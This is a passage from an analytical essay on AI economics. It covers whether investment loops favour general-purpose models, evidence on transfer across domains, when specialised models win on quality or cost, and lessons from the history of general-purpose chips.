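When a is below one, spending settles at a fixed level wherever it starts. When a is above one, spending that starts below a threshold shrinks toward zero, and spending that starts above it grows faster and faster. In the table, r is 2 when a is 0.8 and 0.5 when a is 1.2, so the fixed level and the threshold are both $32 billion.

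| | a = 0.8, starting at $20 billion | a = 0.8, starting at $40 billion | a = 1.2, starting at $20 billion | a = 1.2, starting at $40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 years | $27 billion | $34 billion | $10 billion | $56 billion |
| After 10 years | $30 billion | $33 billion | $1.7 billion | $127 billion |
| After 20 years | $32 billion | $32 billion | almost nothing | $166 trillion |

The last figure is more than the world's yearly output, so the value of a cannot stay above one forever. It has to fall as AI runs out of work to take over. This happens sooner for a specialised system because its field is smaller. General systems therefore have more room to grow in this model, but the model does not show that they grow faster from the start.

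The share of value that sellers keep has a large effect. If competition halves r, the resting level in the first case falls from $32 billion to $1 billion, and the threshold in the second rises from $32 billion to just over $1 trillion. Price competition between developers might therefore stop the circle even if a were well above one. The other part of r is how much a company chooses to reinvest, which depends on who controls the company. Under Anthropic's amended filing, its founders' company will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest will be able to elect a majority of the board. New shareholders would therefore be unable to force Anthropic to pay dividends instead of building data centres.

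Investment might also respond less than proportionally to value, in which case loop strength equals *a* times the response. If the response is 0.58, as in the study of drug prices, an *a* of 1.2 gives a loop strength of only 0.7, and *a* would have to exceed 1.7 for the loop to sustain itself. But excited investors could push the response above one for a while.

Altman's own wording is stronger than this model, because he calls the rise in value "super-exponential". Taken literally, that means value eventually outgrows Cᵃ for any value of a. Loop strength would then eventually exceed one, which would justify Altman's optimism about investment. But this conclusion depends on the third observation, which nobody has measured. The essay gives prices for the second observation and points to scaling laws for the first, but it offers no measurements for the third.

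### Trying to measure a

The nearest thing to an estimate comes from *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026), a paper on whether the growth of AI will lead to more renewable energy or more fossil fuel. In their model, the answer depends on whether the value of AI rises faster with capability than its energy use does. Value is proportional to x to the power λ and energy use to x to the power 1 + α, where x is capability. Doubling energy use therefore multiplies value by 2 to the power λ/(1 + α). If spending is proportional to energy use, that exponent equals a.

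Gui and Dai estimated λ, the market-scaling exponent, from private investment in AI and the best MMMU score in 2023, 2024 and 2025. MMMU is a test with questions from many academic subjects. They estimated 1 + α to be 2.467 from data centres' electricity use. The last column below divides λ by 1 + α.

| Region | Market-scaling exponent | 95 percent confidence interval | Implied a |
|---|---|---|---|
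| United States | 3.46 | −19.3 to 26.2 | 1.40 |
| China | 3.19 | −34.6 to 41.0 | 1.29 |
| European Union | 1.98 | −11.1 to 15.0 | 0.80 |

The estimates are too imprecise to show where the circle sustains itself. The point estimates imply that it does so in the United States and China and dies away in Europe, but the intervals run from absurdly negative numbers, at which better AI would be worth less, to absurdly high ones. Each region has only three data points, and the European score for 2023 is a guess based on a different test. Gui and Dai acknowledge these limits and treat the figures as scenarios. They add that estimates from model prices, which they describe as only indicative, would imply that the circle sustains itself in the United States and Europe but dies away in China.

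More years of data would narrow the intervals but wouldn't fix the deeper problems. Gui and Dai use investment as a stand-in for what customers will pay. That would make a test of the feedback argument circular, because the argument is supposed to explain investment. Much of the money also comes from outside investors, who can invest more for reasons that have little to do with the latest models. If the American market had doubled steadily over those three years only because businesses were getting used to AI, that would have added about 1.8 to the exponent. Without that addition, the implied a would be about 0.7.

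Better algorithms cause a similar error. Suppose a developer doubles its spending and the value of its models triples. The obvious estimate of a is 1.58, since 2 to the power 1.58 is 3. But if better algorithms also made each dollar three times as effective, the developer's effective spending rose sixfold, and a is only 0.61. The higher figure is right if the developer's own research produced the algorithms, because they are then part of what the money bought, and the lower figure is right if they came from published work or from rivals.

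When prices fall, customers can get ten times as much use from a model while revenue stays flat, and an estimate based on revenue will miss the increase. That omission may be appropriate for the feedback argument, since developers can't reinvest what their customers save, but Altman's claim is about the value to society.

Rapid growth also doesn't show that the loop strength, a, is above one. If a is 0.5 and outside progress in algorithms doubles what a dollar buys every year, spending in the model eventually doubles every year too. The growth stops if the outside progress does. We would expect the soaring investment seen in AI if a were 1.2, but also if a were 0.5 and outside progress were steady.

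### Measured gains in capability

Capability is easier to track than value. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times how long tasks take a skilled person and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, which it calls the model's "time horizon". In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November 2026, reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace the horizon grows about tenfold in a year.

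Such growth is consistent with Altman's logarithm, in which capability rises slowly as spending grows rapidly, if capability is measured in doublings of the time horizon rather than in hours. On that scale, capability rises by a steady three or so doublings a year, which exponentially growing spending could produce. How fast value rises with capability therefore depends on the scale chosen for capability. In the model above, a does not depend on that choice because it relates value directly to money.

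METR's results are consistent with a link from investment to capability, though they don't separate the effect of money from that of better ideas. Google DeepMind has been more specific about causes. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that in October 2026 the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate, and when one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, the company credited more computing power and investment in its organisation.

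That is evidence for the capability link and against the shortcut in which AI improves itself without first needing customers. The evidence on the shortcut has already become less clear. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The two statements may be compatible if that help has only just begun to matter, or if it offsets the growing difficulty of research.

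Neither measurement is strong evidence about breadth. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so a model that could program for 27 hours and do nothing else would get the same score as one that could also run a payroll department. DeepMind's finding is about the pace of progress on a single index, which could rise because models learned new kinds of work or got better at the old ones. Testing whether investment produces generality requires comparing general-purpose and specialised models on the same jobs.

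## Whether general-purpose models do narrow jobs better

A general-purpose model can beat a specialised one at the specialist's own job because skills learned on one kind of work can transfer to another, and because most fields have too little data to train a good model from nothing. A small calculation shows how the two reasons combine. Let D be the amount of data from the field itself, E the amount from everywhere else, and t the transfer rate, meaning how much an outside example teaches about the field compared with an inside one:

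useful data = D + t × E

Suppose a field has 1 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) and t is one percent. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, compares the roughly 3.3 billion tokens used to train BERT, Google's 2018 language model, with the 2 trillion used for a more recent general model. BERT's data would be worth 33 million tokens from the field, so a model trained on the field's own text would easily do better. The newer model's data would be worth 20 billion, twenty times what the field has. The guide reaches a similar conclusion without the formula. It predicts that training on a single field's text will bring less and less advantage as general models improve, and it recommends that researchers fine-tune the newest general model, which means training it a little further on their own examples.

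The formula also suggests that specialized models should remain competitive where t is zero, because no amount of outside data helps, or where a field has so much data of its own that it doesn't need any from elsewhere. Go is an example of the second case, because a program can generate data by playing against itself millions of times.

### How well skills transfer

In experiments, training a model on one kind of reasoning problem has improved its performance on other kinds, but unevenly. *When Domains Interact* (2026) describes training a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on problems from one domain at a time: maths, science, logic or puzzles. Every version gained about 20 percentage points on a maths test, including the one trained only on puzzles, though training on maths problems worked best. Science scores rose less when the model was trained on other domains than when it was trained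 on science. Logic and puzzle scores hardly changed unless the model was trained on the same kind of problem.

Since puzzles seem unlikely to teach algebra, the model had probably already learned the maths in its broad initial training, and practice at reasoning of any sort brought it out. If so, the model's breadth came from general training, and money spent later on one field only revealed it.

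Experiments have also produced conflicting results on whether training on code helps with maths. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes a reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) trained only on code. It scored 3.3 points higher than an existing reward model at judging code and 4.9 points higher at judging maths. But *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), which trained models to pick the best of several candidate answers, found that maths training helped with code while code training did little for maths. Its models also improved less at choosing programs than at choosing maths answers, partly because faulty programs can pass incomplete tests, which makes the training signal noisier.

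The most discouraging result comes from *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026), in which models fine-tuned on competition maths failed on programming problems, and vice versa. Some had no earlier training on language, so they may have had nothing general to draw on.

For the breadth link, this means a company can't count on spending in one field to make its model competent in another. Training a model to program better, for example, may or may not improve its maths. Training it broadly from the start is more dependable but costs more.

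### Broad training for a narrow product

A developer can also train a general model and then narrow it to one job. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a scaled-down version of GPT-4o trained further on protein data. The company's life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, is a larger example. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* says that only eligible organisations can use it, through a trusted-access programme. In OpenAI's tests, it beat GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in all five categories, including chemistry and tool use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind*. A later version combines the coding and tool use of GPT-5.5 with greater skill in medicinal chemistry and genomics, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*.

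Rosalind's win over GPT-5.4 shows that narrow tuning helps, but it is not evidence against broad training, which Rosalind also depends on. Comparisons between "general" and "specialised" models often obscure this, because many specialised models began as general ones. Only a few, such as AlphaFold, were trained from scratch for their field.

If adapted models do narrow jobs best, somebody still has to pay for their broad training, and investment will go much as the market argument predicts. But the systems that customers use every day could be narrow.

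### Finance and medicine

BloombergGPT is the standard example of a specialised model losing to a general one. Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained the 50-billion-parameter model primarily on its own archive of financial news, filings and prices. Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025) write in *From Model Design to Organizational Design* that it did better than GPT-3 on financial tasks, such as judging the sentiment of news about shares, but worse outside finance. GPT-4, however, beat BloombergGPT on specialised financial tasks and was also strong on general ones.

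GPT-4 also had more parameters, more varied data and more computing power, so the comparison doesn't show whether its breadth or its size made the difference. An equally large financial model might have beaten it. But Bloomberg would have had to recover the cost from finance alone, whereas OpenAI could spread the cost of GPT-4 over every field it sold into. So breadth may have helped partly by making a larger model affordable.

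A general model also outscored a specialized one in medicine in 2023. Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft gave GPT-4 no additional medical training and improved only the prompts. For each exam question, their method showed the model similar solved questions, had it reason step by step, and took a vote over several attempts with the answer options shuffled. GPT-4 reached 90.2 percent on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, against 86.5 percent for Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model. Med-PaLM 2 was a general model that Google had tuned for medicine, so the result counts against tuning but is little evidence about training a medical model from scratch.

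More recent medical tests are more informative because they hold size roughly constant. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) reports that extra medical training clearly improved models with 7 billion parameters but made a 24-billion-parameter model worse. The larger model still beat all the smaller ones by a wide margin, with or without the extra training. The method used to merge the medical and general versions may explain some of the larger model's decline.

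*MedMeta* (2026) tested models on writing the conclusions of medical meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. When the models could consult relevant source material, neither experts nor AI judges found a significant difference between Google's medical model MedGemma and its general counterpart Gemma. When the models had to rely on what they had learned in training, the AI judges rated MedGemma higher. Tuning seems to have helped MedGemma mostly with recalling information, which a search engine can supply to either model.

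Tuning can also make a model worse. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a medically tuned version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B understood medical jargon less well than the general version and was more overconfident about it. This is one small model and one tuning recipe, so the result doesn't show that medical tuning is useless. But buyers of a medical model should probably check first that it outperforms the model it was tuned from.

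### Hand-written strategies at a programming olympiad

In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI compared two ways of improving the same line of models. It built a specialised model, o1-ioi, by training o1, a general reasoning model, further on programming problems and giving it a hand-written strategy for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. It also kept training a general model, o3, and let it develop its own methods.

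For each part of each problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs and ran them on test inputs it had also generated. It grouped programs that gave the same outputs, scored the groups, and submitted the best candidates, starting with the hardest parts. The rules allowed 50 submissions per problem.

OpenAI also ran the models on simulated contests from CodeForces, a competition website that rates programmers as chess federations rate players.

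| System | CodeForces rating | Percentile among competitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without reasoning training | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, with extra training on code | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, plus a filter for programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, with the full strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

"Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models" reports that specialising OpenAI's o1 for programming contests raised its Codeforces rating by 541 points. Extra training added 134 of those points, and a simple filter that rejected programs failing the public tests added more than half. OpenAI's later model, o3, scored 510 points higher than the specialised o1 without a hand-written strategy for programming.

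At the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the field. Choosing submissions at random from the same candidate programs would have averaged 156. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal line of about 360. The specialised system was therefore already generating programs good enough for a gold medal, but it mostly failed to select them.

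OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems, and it scored 395.64 within the 50-submission limit, from about 1,000 candidates per problem. During training, o3 had developed a way to check its work by writing a slow but obviously correct program and comparing the outputs with those of its fast one. This does some of what the hand-written strategy did for o1-ioi, and it isn't tied to the format of one contest. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, o3 beat o1 by 22.8 points, and OpenAI gave neither model a specialised strategy for that test.

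The comparison was uneven because OpenAI trained o3 with much more computing power than o1. The version of o3 that took the olympiad test also had newer training data, though none from after the contest. The paper doesn't report what o3 would have scored with the hand-written strategy added.

A later result suggests that such strategies still help. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports that much the same method of mass generation, grouping, ranking and rationed submissions brought the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad. A hand-built layer can therefore make up for a weaker model, but it may lose its advantage when the next general model arrives, as happened to o1-ioi within about six months.

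### Specialists and a generalist in an auction

In the *Economy of Minds* trial, where specialised agents did about as well as a generalist with every tool, the specialisation is also outside the model, because every agent is the same frozen language model with different instructions. At each step of a task, the agents whose instructions tell them to act are eligible, and the highest bidder among them acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, so an agent earns money by leaving the task in a state that others will pay to take over. Success at the task brings in money from outside. Agents also pay rent, and the system removes those that go broke and makes altered copies of the rich ones.

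The financial questions required four tools, and each specialist had one of them. The generalist multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then shrank back to a single agent for the rest of the run. The specialists in company filings and web search grew to roughly five to eight agents. *Economy of Minds* attributes this to how the instructions evolved. The filings agent kept getting corrections for the same few mistakes, such as using the wrong fiscal year or confusing one division's figure with the company total, while the generalist's corrections didn't focus on a few mistakes in this way.

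However, the auction is a poor imitation of a market. The system sets each agent's bid slightly above the highest competing bid the first time the agent is eligible, and the bid never changes after that. A high bid therefore doesn't reflect an estimate of how well the agent will do. No customer compares prices either.

Dividing the work among specialists did not always help. On the financial questions, the group of specialists averaged 52.5 percent, compared with 45 percent for one agent with all the tools. On maths problems with a Llama model, the group averaged 43.9 percent, while a single unrestricted agent scored 51.9 percent. The 57 percent in the paper's headline comparison came from the group's best run.

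The outcome of the auctions could suit a supplier of general-purpose models, since one general model played every part. Choosing among the leading models gives a similar result. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) found that no single model led every category in July and August 2026. For instance, Claude Fable 5 was ahead at programming across a large codebase, and GPT-5.6 Sol at long professional tasks. But on the tests, sending each task to the better of those two gained as much as a perfect choice among all the models would have. A customer who wants specialists may therefore need only two models, both general-purpose.

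### Protein design

Protein design should be hard for a language model because the data are three-dimensional shapes and amino acid sequences rather than prose. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding to all five target molecules.

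According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to the targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Onava, a protein company, made 322 of them, and 35 of these (10.9 percent) bound. More than half of the 35 bound to one target, IL-17A, which had 18, while only one bound to TrkA, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese report.

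RFdiffusion, a specialised model for designing protein shapes, had a success rate of 19 percent in its original 2023 paper. Three of its five targets were also among OpenAI's five, but OpenAI points out that the success rate depends heavily on how strictly the candidates are screened and what counts as binding. A fair test would screen shapes from both models in the same way and have the same laboratory test them.

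In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 rewrote the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of 182 designs (70 percent) still attached to their target. That rate is much higher because the model was altering proteins that already worked.

General models beat specialised ones on some of the computer tests. On MotifBench, which tests the design of proteins around a given fragment, OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded 43.7 percent of the time and RFdiffusion 27.8 percent. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. At predicting how small molecules fit into proteins, GPT-6.2 was right in about 93 percent of cases, against 50 percent for DiffDock-L, a specialised model, according to 金融界's *OpenAI称GPT-6无需专用生物模型可设计蛋白质结构，但筛选仍依赖专用模型* (2026). oaoage notes that memorised examples may have inflated some of the benchmark scores. The general models also take instructions in plain language, such as how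 many helices a protein should have.

General-purpose models remain behind specialised ones at predicting a protein's complete structure from its sequence, the job AlphaFold made famous. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where biologists have deposited measured structures for decades, and from comparisons of related sequences across species. In the formula, D is large and t is small. OpenAI's researchers also needed specialised structure predictors, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, to screen their candidates.

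A general model can now take over one stage of specialised work, arguably the more creative one, while specialists still handle the stages around it. That is a big change from 2023, when nobody would have entered a chatbot in this contest. It is also strong evidence of transfer, because GPT-6.2 did the design with reasoning and ordinary code.

### Where specialised models still win

The clearest example from 2026 of specialized models outperforming general ones is in relation extraction, the task of reading a sentence and recording how two things in it are connected, for example that a person founded a company. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) compared small tuned models with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on seven sets of sentences.

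| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, tuned, shown two examples | 0.844 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, tuned, shown two examples | 0.828 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, tuned, shown no examples | 0.821 |
| GPT-5.4, shown no examples | 0.693 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, shown no examples | 0.662 |

The Qwen model has only half a billion parameters. Both large models received a list of the permitted relations but no solved examples, while the small ones had trained on the task. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the labelling habits of whoever prepared the data, which the large models had no chance to learn. A business with its own rules for labelling documents wants a model that has learned them, so the small models' advantage is useful to it even if they don't read better. Giving GPT-5.4 a few dozen solved examples would show how much of that advantage remains.

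In materials science, a specialized model did about as well as the best general model, GPT-6 Astra. *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of difficult research problems, reports that training on materials science raised the score of an open 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 36.7 to 55.4 percent. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7 percent, with a margin of error larger than the difference, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47.3 percent. The specialized model again started as a general one. Its gain of nearly 19 points is far larger than any in the medical tests, presumably because the small model had seen much less materials science than medicine.

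Older statistical methods also remain competitive. Hasan and colleagues say narrow models are often more accurate than human judgement at credit scoring, fraud detection and predicting which customers will leave. They don't test language models on these jobs, but the jobs suit specialist models because the data are tables of transactions, a bank eventually learns which loans went bad, and a decision on a card payment must be made in a fraction of a second. Weather forecasting is similar. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from about four decades of global weather records, and each of its forecasts can be checked against the actual weather within days.

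Most of these fields have a large stock of examples with known answers and an output of a fixed kind, and many use data that look nothing like text. In much office work, by contrast, the material is mostly ordinary language, and few companies have thousands of graded examples of a good negotiation or a sensible reply to an unusual complaint. General-purpose models therefore probably produce better results in much of the work behind the wage-based market estimates, though specialized models can still win some of that work by being cheaper to run.

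## When a specialised system is the cheaper choice

A specialised system can win a customer without doing the job better than a general-purpose model, as long as it does the job well enough for less money. But somebody has to pay to build it, so it needs enough work to earn that cost back:

number of tasks × saving per task > F

Suppose a specialised system costs $5 million to build and $2 per thousand tasks to run, while a general-purpose model costs $10 per thousand. The specialised system saves $8 per thousand tasks, so it pays for itself after 625 million tasks. An insurer that handles a few million claims a year would never recover that cost, but a large card network that checked every payment for fraud could recover it within days.

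If the general-purpose model's price halves to $5, the saving shrinks to $3 and the threshold rises to almost 1.7 billion tasks. If the price falls to $2, the specialised system can't be cheaper at any number of tasks. The tasks also have to be done before the system is out of date. At the original prices, a system that lasts three years needs about 210 million tasks a year, while one that lasts six months needs them at a rate of 1.25 billion a year.

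### How fast the saving disappears

General-purpose models have been getting cheaper quickly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates that the price of a model of a given quality falls by about 70 percent a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, maths and programming falls five- to tenfold a year. On the science test, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

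The table applies these rates to the example. It assumes that the specialised system always costs $2 per thousand tasks to run and that its owner replaces it after three years.

| Yearly fall in the general-purpose model's price | Months until the saving is gone | Tasks needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 208 million |
| 1.7-fold (41 percent) | 36 | 555 million |
| 3.3-fold (70 percent) | 16 | 1.3 billion |
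| 5-fold (80 percent) | 12 | 1.7 billion |
| 10-fold (90 percent) | 8 | 2.4 billion |
| 31-fold (97 percent) | 6 | 3.6 billion |

If the price falls 70 percent a year, the owner of a specialised system needs six times as much work for it as at a constant price, and has only 16 months to find that work. The price falls slowly for performance at the low end of the science test, which helps specialised systems because small models are most likely to do well at easy, repetitive work.

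List prices seem to follow the opposite pattern. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that prices per token halve every 1.1 years among the cheapest models and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, with no such rapid decline in the top tier. This is probably because the top tier always contains the newest models, whose prices stay high, while last year's best performance becomes available in a cheaper tier.

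A customer who insists on the newest model may even pay more each year. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on these tests rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are bigger and write more text while reasoning. If a specialised system can do the work, it saves such a customer more every year.

The table also understates the case for specialised systems in one respect, because better chips and software make them cheaper to run too. If both running costs fall by 70 percent a year, the specialised system needs about 770 million tasks a year to break even, instead of 1.3 billion. It stays cheaper by the same percentage, but that percentage saves fewer dollars each year to set against the $5 million spent at the start.

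How soon a system goes out of date depends on the job. Zhang and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch models by changing a single line of text. In programming, a new frontier model lost half its share of use in about nine weeks. In role-play it took seven months, and in translation the share did not fall. The models studied were mostly general-purpose, but a specialised translation system should also age slowly if customers see little reason to move to newer ones.

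### Many small uses or a few large ones

The break-even rule depends on the size of each use, which can't be worked out from the total size of the market. *The division of inventive labor and the extent of the market* (Bresnahan and Gambardella, 1998) distinguishes two ways a market can grow. It can gain distinct uses, which favours a general tool because its makers can spread its cost across all of them. It can also grow because existing uses get larger, which favours dedicated tools because each use can then cover the cost of its own.

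Suppose a general-purpose model costs $1 billion to build, while a dedicated system costs $5 million to build for each use. The general-purpose model also costs $8 more per thousand tasks to run. The table leaves out the running cost of $2 per thousand tasks that both options share.

| Market | Total tasks | Cost with one general-purpose model | Cost with dedicated systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 uses of 100 million tasks | 100 billion | $1.8 billion | $5 billion |
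| 10,000 uses of 100 million tasks | 1 trillion | $9 billion | $50 billion |
| 1,000 uses of 1 billion tasks | 1 trillion | $9 billion | $5 billion |

The market grows tenfold in both of the lower rows, yet the general-purpose model is far cheaper in one and nearly twice as expensive in the other. Growth in total market size can therefore push development toward either general or specialised systems. This is a serious gap in the argument that bigger markets favour general systems. An estimate of $30 trillion of possible work doesn't fill it, because it doesn't show how the work divides into uses.

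Current usage is quite concentrated. Programming accounts for half of the text that OpenRouter classifies by purpose, which makes it an obvious candidate for dedicated tools. But programming includes jobs as different as fixing a web page and writing software for a satellite. If those jobs need different tools, programming is really many separate uses, and the general-purpose model keeps its advantage.

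Adam Smith argued in 1776 that the size of the market limits the division of labour. On the scattered farms of the Scottish Highlands, he wrote, every farmer had to be butcher, baker and brewer for his own family, because no trade had enough customers to occupy a person full-time. Applied to AI, his argument seems to imply that specialised systems will replace general ones as the market grows.

Smith's claim does predict specialised systems when individual uses grow, just as a village that starts to buy enough bread can support a baker. But a firm that makes a general tool and sells it to every trade is also a specialist. A cutler can sell knives to the baker, the brewer and the butcher, and can make a living more easily when there are more trades to sell to. A company that only trains general-purpose models therefore fits Smith's claim as well as one that only reads X-rays.

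### Scarce data, unpredictable needs and coordination

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discussed the choice between specialised and general systems in 2020, soon after GPT-3 came out. He pointed out that specialised systems often perform better and are often easier to build, and that cells and workers tend to specialise as organisms and economies grow. He then gave several reasons why AI might move toward general systems instead.

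Scarce data can make a specialised system more expensive to build. If there were a trillion Shakespearean sonnets, the best way to build a sonnet writer would probably be to train it only on those. Shakespeare wrote 154, so a developer has to train the model on English in general and then adapt it. This raises F in the break-even rule, because the developer has to pay for broad training before specialising the system. Garfinkel noted that the finished system could still be narrow, as GPT-Rosalind later was.

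Unpredictable needs also favour a general system, as in the subtraction test. They affect cost too, because a company whose needs keep changing may not repeat any single task 625 million times, even if all its tasks together reach that total.

Finally, separate systems need coordination that a single system doesn't. Somebody has to build the software that divides the work and keeps track of each system's progress, and a mistake in passing a task along can cost more than the specialised systems save.

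Garfinkel also suggested how a defender of specialised services might reply. AI could become so good at research and development that it produces a new narrow system whenever someone needs one and coordinates the existing ones. F would then be close to zero. He was unsure whether this reply was convincing in the long run. It would weaken the arguments about unpredictability and coordination, but only by relying on an AI that is itself general, as in the subtraction test.

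The developers of general tools face uncertainty too, since they have to invest before they know all the uses. Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, models the incentive to invent something that others may later build on:

incentive = value on its own − research cost + k × inventor's share of the later value

Here k is the inventor's estimate of the chance of finding a later use that works. Suppose an invention costs $1 billion, is worth $800 million on its own, and would earn its inventor another $500 million from later uses. An inventor who is certain of finding those uses (k = 1) expects a $300 million profit, while one who puts k at 0.2 expects to lose $100 million and doesn't invest. When an AI company tells investors about trillions of dollars of possible work, it is in effect arguing that k is high.

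### How general-purpose chips lost their largest customers

Computer chips are the best historical test of the market argument because they have shifted both towards general-purpose designs and back towards specialised ones. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) attributes the rise of the general-purpose processor partly to technical breakthroughs and partly to a feedback loop between better products and a larger market.

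In 1969 Busicom, a Japanese calculator maker, asked Intel for a new chip. Intel decided to build a processor that could do any kind of computing, depending on the software, instead of a chip that did only what the calculator needed. This processor became the Intel 4004 of 1971. Sales of such processors paid for better ones, which more industries bought, and those sales paid for further improvements.

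Specialised chips existed throughout this period but were usually a poor investment. Between 2000 and 2004, the performance per dollar of general-purpose processors rose by 48 percent a year. A company that designed a chip ten times as fast for its own purposes would have lost that lead in about six years, and would also have had to rewrite its software for the chip.

A general product can also fail to start the cycle, as the electric motor did. In the 1910s Hamilton Beach sold a "home motor" for $11.50 that could drive several household appliances. If motors had improved as fast as processors later did, one standard motor might now power everything in the kitchen. But powerful motors stayed expensive, so manufacturers fitted each appliance with its own motor.

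The yearly gain in performance per dollar of general-purpose processors then fell to 29 percent between 2004 and 2008 and to 8 percent between 2008 and 2013. In their longer working paper, Thompson and Spanuth (2018) calculate how many specialised chips a buyer would need for a custom design to pay off if it costs $30 million to develop.

| Speed-up from specialising | Chips needed when general chips gained 48 percent a year | Chips needed at 8 percent a year |
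|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The exact numbers deserve little weight because the calculation assumes that a buyer keeps the specialised chip for as long as the same money would have kept them supplied with general ones. For the 81,000 chips in the bottom row, that is about 17 years, far longer than most people would keep a processor. But the overall trend is convincing: when general chips improve slowly, a specialised one stays ahead for longer, and smaller users can afford it.

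Large users were the first to switch from general-purpose chips to specialised ones. In 2013 Google calculated that it would have to double its data centre capacity if people used its voice search for three minutes a day. It designed its own chip for neural networks instead, at an estimated cost of tens of millions of dollars, and reported a gain equal to seven years of normal progress.

Each customer who switches to specialised chips takes away revenue that would have helped pay for better general-purpose chips. General-purpose chips then improve more slowly, which gives the next customer a reason to switch. Thompson and Spanuth expect computing to split into a fast lane, for uses large enough to support their own chips, and a slow lane for all other uses.

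### Where the comparison with AI holds

As with chips, whether a specialised AI model is cheaper depends on how much work a use provides and how fast the general product improves. Large users should again be the first to switch to specialised systems. A bank with billions of similar messages to sort can justify a system of its own, but a small firm with small amounts of many kinds of work can't.

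The most important difference is that general-purpose models are still improving very fast. Their price is falling five- to tenfold a year, much faster than the 48 percent rate of the early 2000s. On this comparison, AI is still in a period like the one when custom chips were usually a mistake.

Specialised models are also much easier to make than specialised chips. A developer can fine-tune a general-purpose model for one job, and do so again when a better model comes out, but nobody can turn an Intel processor into a chip for neural networks. A specialised model therefore benefits from general progress that would make a specialised chip outdated.

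Customers who leave can also come back more easily. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that adapting software to a new chip costs $11 per line of code, or about $1 million for a program of 100,000 lines, which discourages moves in either direction. Many customers of AI models can switch by changing a line of text, though a company that has retrained a model, tested it and built software around its quirks would lose more by switching.

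The most common specialised chips are graphics processors, which made it affordable to train large neural networks because they do thousands of simple calculations at once. Specialised hardware thus helped to produce general-purpose AI, so the market can evidently favour narrow products at one level and broad ones at the level above.

### Small models, distillation and routing

Current arguments for specialised systems are mostly arguments for small language models. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by researchers at the chip company NVIDIA, defines a small model as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to be practical for one user. In 2025, most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters met this definition.

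"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" argues for using small models in AI agents, which complete a job by calling a language model many times. Most of these calls are repetitive, such as extracting a date or filling in a form for another program. Broad abilities don't help with these tasks, and a general model may cause problems if it answers in the wrong format. The paper estimates that running a 7-billion-parameter model costs between a tenth and a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion parameters.

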